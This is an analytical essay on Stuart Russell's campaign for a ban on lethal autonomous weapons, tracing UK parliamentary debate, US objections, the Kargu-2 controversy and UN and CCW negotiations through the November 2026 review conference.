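In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Russell gave evidence by video link on 15 June. He began by saying that Britain had always acted in good faith in the Geneva talks, then described what puzzled him about its policy.

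In 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that Britain had "no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention". In 2021 the British delegation in Geneva said it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". But Britain also opposed a treaty banning such weapons. Russell said that if these weapons could decide a war, the policy amounted to "military suicide", because Britain was renouncing them while insisting that its enemies be allowed to have them.

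The only explanation he could find was that Britain meant something different by "autonomous". The Ministry of Defence had defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Article 36's *Lords AI committee* treats as science fiction. The ministry called a system that follows set rules "automated" and held that its outcome could always be predicted, as Army Technology explains. A weapon that works like Russell's chess program fits neither category, because it does not understand anyone's intentions and its programmer cannot predict its choices.

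Russell told the House of Lords committee that Britain's definition of autonomous weapons was so demanding that the country was "not denying itself anything except for weapons that may never exist". He added that the definition made a ban hard to draft, because negotiators can prohibit part of a broad category but cannot narrow one that is already empty. He recalled that in 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, had answered a letter from AI researchers by saying that it was too soon to ban "something we simply cannot define".

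This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the remark about military suicide. If Britain has renounced only imaginary weapons, it is still free to build real ones and can oppose a treaty without contradicting itself. It can fairly be criticised for making a promise that sounds broader than it is. Another Lords committee made a related point in 2018, warning that unclear language could lead to "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry".

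Other witnesses were divided about definitions, according to UK Parliament transcripts. Christian Enemark told the committee that Britain seemed to be an international outlier, and that the government seemed to prefer talking about "AI-enabled weapons systems". Noam Lubell, a professor who gave evidence at another session, preferred principles and rules that apply to any system, however it is defined. He pointed out that a definition of weapons could miss problems earlier in an attack, such as software that wrongly identifies an object as a target. That is a good reason to have broader rules as well. But a ban has to specify what it prohibits, so Lubell's approach would suit a code of conduct better than the ban Russell wants.

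The peers also asked what standards should apply if armies do use autonomous weapons. Russell scorned a declaration on responsible use that the United States had published that February, saying that almost all its requirements would "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches". He suggested that NATO countries write common standards, as independent experts had done in the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how the law of war applies to cyberwarfare. AI researchers would need to work on the standards with people who had made such decisions in combat. He also recommended large, realistic simulations in which testers try to trick the system into bad judgments. But he doubted that any laboratory could test for proportionality and necessity, because these depend on the whole military situation.

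### The committee's report and the government's answer

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It found that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, a slightly different criticism from Russell's charge that the definition was too narrow. But the committee asked the government to define fully autonomous weapons in nearly the same terms as he does, and to add a separate category for partially autonomous weapons, which make only some targeting decisions themselves.

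In February 2024, the government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) said the government did not intend to adopt one "at this time" because campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and this was "a threat to UK Defence interests" while Russia was at war in Ukraine. The government expected adversaries to use treaties to restrain Britain while secretly or openly pursuing such weapons themselves.

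Russell had suspected that Britain's wording helped it avoid a treaty, and the government now said fairly openly that it was avoiding a definition for that reason. In *Proceed in Harmony*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK mocked the idea that adopting a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian attack. But the government was worried about a treaty that Britain would keep and Russia would break. This is a serious objection, and Russell's inspection proposals only partly meet it.

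The government also had a technical objection to the committee's definition, which depends on what a weapon can do, whatever controls its users apply. A ban could therefore cover a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously, because of its "underlying system potential". The government called this an unacceptable constraint. Russell sees that potential as the problem, and the air gap he proposes is meant to remove it. He would not allow armies to have weapons that could become autonomous, while the government wanted to keep them and control how its forces use them.

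The committee asked for less than Russell did on a treaty. It called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" and wanted Britain to lead the effort. But it accepted that this might be a binding treaty or non-binding measures, as UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare* reported. The committee's proposal would have prohibited systems that do not comply with humanitarian law. Russell had told the committee that such weapons are already illegal, so the prohibition would add little to existing law, and it would not stop a state from mass-producing small weapons that can be used lawfully.

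The government replied that humanitarian law was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". It considered the expert group in Geneva the right place for more talks and pointed to the draft articles that Britain had co-sponsored there in March 2023. It did not offer to support a new ban. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, complained in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* that talk of "responsible" AI had replaced serious discussion of ethics. She said it also let Western governments present themselves as responsible and their rivals as irresponsible by nature.

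The committee did adopt one of Russell's phrases, warning the government against the "sole-ownership fallacy" of assuming that enemies won't have autonomous weapons too. Russell uses the phrase to argue for a ban, but the committee used it to argue for better protection of British systems against enemy weapons. The government answered that this work was under way, and neither it nor the committee agreed to a ban.

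When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who had sat on the committee, asked the minister to reconsider. He cited Russell's evidence that vague terms were damaging cooperation between governments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). By then the government was understood to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous". Browne considered this a small improvement, although the definition left words such as "goals" and "unpredictable" undefined. Some other peers wanted fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries, Computer Weekly reported.

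### Briefing papers and Terminator pictures

Russell told the committee about a smaller change at the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress. He said that until 2022 its short explainer on autonomous weapons listed arguments for and against them but left out the one he considers most important, that they could become weapons of mass destruction. He said the service had since added it, but not what prompted the revision.

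He also thought that newspapers had gradually stopped putting a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. This mattered to him because the pictures led readers to believe that the weapons were far off. In his 2022 essay he gave some of the credit to *Slaughterbots*, because editors had begun to use stills from it instead. By 2023 he had also noticed that the pictures were changing because the articles were now often about a real weapon that some army was fielding. He based all this on his own reading of the press rather than a count of the pictures.

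## Statements in Geneva and the results of the treaty talks

The Sixth Review Conference met in Geneva for five days in December 2021 and could have given the expert group a negotiating mandate. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* counted 68 countries that wanted a legal instrument. Russia and the United States opposed one, and either could block it under the consensus rule. The United States had called that year for a non-binding code of conduct. The conference agreed only that the expert group would meet for another ten days in 2022.

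Amnesty International UK and the Stop Killer Robots coalition concluded that willing states should negotiate in another forum, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister also called for new international law.

### Why governments oppose a treaty

Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, set out the American case in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*. He thought existing law was sufficient because the US military already reviews every new weapon for compliance with humanitarian law. The reviewers consider where forces will use the weapon, with what tactics and under which rules of engagement. If a weapon fails the review, the military redesigns it or does not deploy it. Ford knew of no persuasive reason why such reviews could not deal with autonomous weapons.

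Ford also doubted that "meaningful human control" was a clear standard. A fighter pilot may fire because the aircraft's software warns that an enemy is about to shoot, and the pilot cannot check the warning. People accept this partly because other humans used judgment in designing the software. Ford inferred that judgment during development may matter more than control at the moment of firing. But the pilot in his example still approves the particular target, so it does not show that an army could do without that approval.

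On civilian casualties, Ford argued that tests could determine whether machines choose targets less accurately than people. He also named settings with few or no civilians, such as a tank battle in the desert, a duel between underwater vehicles, or a ship's guns firing automatically at incoming missiles. Russell would accept some of these, including the ship's guns.

Ford's strongest argument was that scrupulous governments would obey a ban on autonomous weapons while others cheated or stayed out. Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons although both belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify. "The rules would work best where you needed them the least," he wrote, and the world's democracies might in effect disarm themselves. The British government gave a similar reason in 2024 for refusing to define the weapons.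 Russia's conduct in Geneva only partly fits this argument. If Russia expected to ignore a treaty without consequences while its rivals obeyed, it would have little reason to resist one, yet it has resisted as hard as any government.

Ford said very little about Russell's main argument, that these weapons could become cheap weapons of mass destruction. He mostly answered campaigners who say that machines lack compassion and will make mistakes. He replied "Well, maybe" to governments that fear an arms race, and warned against basing strategy on fear.

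Britain also relies on existing law. Russell told the House of Lords committee that Britain sees no need to ban weapons that can comply with humanitarian law, and holds that weapons that cannot comply are already illegal. By this reasoning no new arms control treaty would ever be necessary, yet Britain joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines.

### The dispute over the Kargu-2

In May 2023 Russell spoke at a CCW meeting in Geneva about the Kargu, a Turkish drone made by STM that he had mentioned in his Reith lecture. Its current version, the Kargu-2, flies at up to 90 miles per hour and carries 3 pounds of explosive, enough to destroy a vehicle. Russell likes the example because the Russian ambassador told him in November 2017 that such weapons were decades away, and Turkey unveiled the Kargu at about that time. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology he wrote that the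 unveiling came earlier in 2017, but he told Zeta Alpha that it came three weeks after the ambassador's remark.

According to Russell, the Turkish ambassador came to the 2023 meeting with a prepared statement, accused the international community of slandering Turkey, and said that the Kargu was not autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was. Russell had copied the original advertisements from an internet archive. A month after the meeting, he told the House of Lords committee that the advertisements "clearly state" that the drone can attack human targets autonomously, using face recognition among other things. He was still waiting for the ambassador's reply.

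The only account of this exchange is Russell's own. If he describes the advertisements correctly, the ambassador was wrong to say that nobody had claimed autonomy for the Kargu, though the drone may not have been able to do what its maker advertised. Russell says that STM and other manufacturers have since toned down their claims and now say that a human operator controls the weapon. The companies may have exaggerated at first, or they may have become more careful about what they admit.

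A March 2021 UN report made the Kargu-2 famous. In it, the panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there the year before, in which drones had attacked the retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. Russell wrote in 2022 that Kargus had autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged" these soldiers. The quoted words are the panel's, but Russell added "autonomously". The panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted combat aircraft or to autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without saying which had made any particular strike. It wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself in Libya, or that one had killed anybody.

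The report is therefore good evidence that someone sent the Kargu-2 to Libya despite the embargo. It is only weak evidence of the first autonomous killing, although many newspapers presented it that way. Russell also wrote that attacking soldiers in full retreat violated the rule of military necessity. This is doubtful, because soldiers who retreat without surrendering generally remain lawful targets.

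### Responsible use, or no use

In February 2023 Russell attended a conference in The Hague on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. He told Zeta Alpha there that the organisers had assumed autonomous weapons would exist and asked how armies could use them responsibly, whereas he wanted governments to decide first whether to allow them. He compared this to holding a conference on the responsible use of biological weapons, which he said everyone would find ridiculous.

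Russell was pleased by one announcement, in which the United States said it would not let AI into the chain of command for launching nuclear weapons.

Russell thought the apparent agreement among governments tended to "evaporate" when examined. About 70 countries had endorsed a statement against weapons that operate completely outside human control. He took this to mean weapons that decide on their own to start a war, which nobody was proposing to build. The weapons under discussion receive a mission from a human, for instance to enter part of a city and kill everyone they find there, so a government could sign the statement and still build them.

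Russell said the war in Ukraine had made progress in Geneva "ridiculously hard", because Russia kept trying to shut down the discussions. China had largely sided with Russia, which made it harder for the United States and China to build trust.

### The General Assembly

After the talks failed in 2021, Russell predicted in Issues in Science and Technology that diplomacy would "inevitably" move to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. He cited as a precedent the nuclear test-ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after a body that worked by consensus had failed to adopt it. But that body had already negotiated the treaty, so the Assembly had a finished text to vote on. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not given it.

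The UN General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2023. Each autumn through 2025, its First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament, approved a resolution on them, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The committee approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in his report the following summer he warned that time was running out for preventive action. He wanted a treaty by 2026.

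In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, with delegates from 144 countries. Stop Killer Robots called it the largest on the subject outside the UN. In its published summary, Austria called for urgent work on a legal instrument, but the conference could not open negotiations.

That summer Stop Killer Robots urged governments to have the Assembly start negotiations itself. Governments chose a much weaker step. Their second resolution, approved by 161 votes to 3 with 13 abstentions, arranged two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Every UN member could take part on equal terms, including the many that have not joined the CCW, and delegates could discuss subjects that the Geneva group had neglected or left out.

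Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva group, opened the consultations with a briefing. In the published text, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he welcomed the wider discussion but defended the CCW because its members include all the major military powers. He preferred taking extra time to reach an agreement that everyone accepted to producing a "quick fix" with little support among those powers.

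The third resolution, in 2025, called on the Geneva group to complete its work with a view to future negotiations. The committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it after voting for the first two. Because the United States had supported those two while opposing a treaty, the large majorities are weak evidence of how many states want one.

Russell was right that the Assembly would become involved, but all three resolutions left the drafting in Geneva. In November 2023 the CCW's members had given the expert group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva could cite this mandate in support.

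### The expert group's draft

In den Bosch put the elements into what he called a rolling text, which he revised after each session. It described what counts as an autonomous weapon, then listed prohibitions, restrictions and rules on responsibility. One passage required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Others would limit the kinds of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself.

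Limiting the number of attacks per weapon would not prevent the mass killing that Russell fears, because each of the small drones he describes destroys itself in a single attack. Limits on the scale of an operation might help, depending on how negotiators defined them. Stop Killer Robots complained in 2024 that the draft did not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a prohibition is the central part of Russell's proposal.

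The group finished its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch welcomed that the report describes the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on cuts. The final text omitted references to predictability, reliability and ethics, and dealt only with humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so it would not normally cover police who use such weapons against protesters, as in one scene of the 2021 film.

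The group also removed all mention of design and development. Russell considers this cut more important than the others, because rules on use alone would not stop mass production.

The Washington Post investigated how the cuts came about. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), it found that the two countries had also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives more of the Post's account. On the last day, delegates met in a closed session, with the UN cameras off and no observers in the room. The Americans and the Russians each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained safeguards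 similar to some that the American diplomats had removed. President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June.

### How many states want what

Campaigners often speak of a majority of states for a treaty, but their counts cover states with different positions. The smallest group is the states that want a ban, of which Human Rights Watch counted 30 in 2020. Russell gave the same number in 2022.

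Many more states want a legally binding instrument, which might prohibit some autonomous weapons and only regulate others. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put their number at 130 in September 2026, counting every state that has expressed general support since the group began monitoring. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower figure in November, midway through the Seventh Review Conference. A summary of Swiss press coverage in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) described nearly 100 countries as favouring talks on a binding "ban", which makes many of them sound closer to Russell's position than they are.

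The third count covers states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In September 2026 there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority. Human Rights Watch presented the 76 as supporters of negotiations on binding rules, but Automated Decision Research noted that some of them had not explicitly supported a binding instrument. They had also endorsed versions of the text that preceded the September cuts.

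Support for a legal instrument was lower among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's session in March 2026. Of these, 13 supported one, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026), drawing on Politico and NPR, reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that delegates then talked informally to get around the veto. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany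 wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the wording changed on the last night. On Friday afternoon the text still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol". By two in the morning on Saturday, the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to "negotiate", and its head said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

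An hour later, negotiators announced that states will spend two more years developing an instrument by consensus, and that the expert group will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted more but softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing.

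The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward". A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had reason to present the result favourably, but the new mandate does go further than the old one, because the expert group now has to draft an instrument rather than formulate elements of one. The old mandate was also about to run out, so without a decision the CCW's work on the subject might have ended. Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) said that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

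Critics compared the result with what the majority had asked for. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result an "empty agreement" that would prolong the talks for years. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the effort to set rules as having "run aground".

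The history of the text supports the critics. "Elaborate" could mean much the same as "negotiate", but the delegates chose it because Russia would not accept "negotiate", and Russia can object again in 2028. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to make rules elsewhere.
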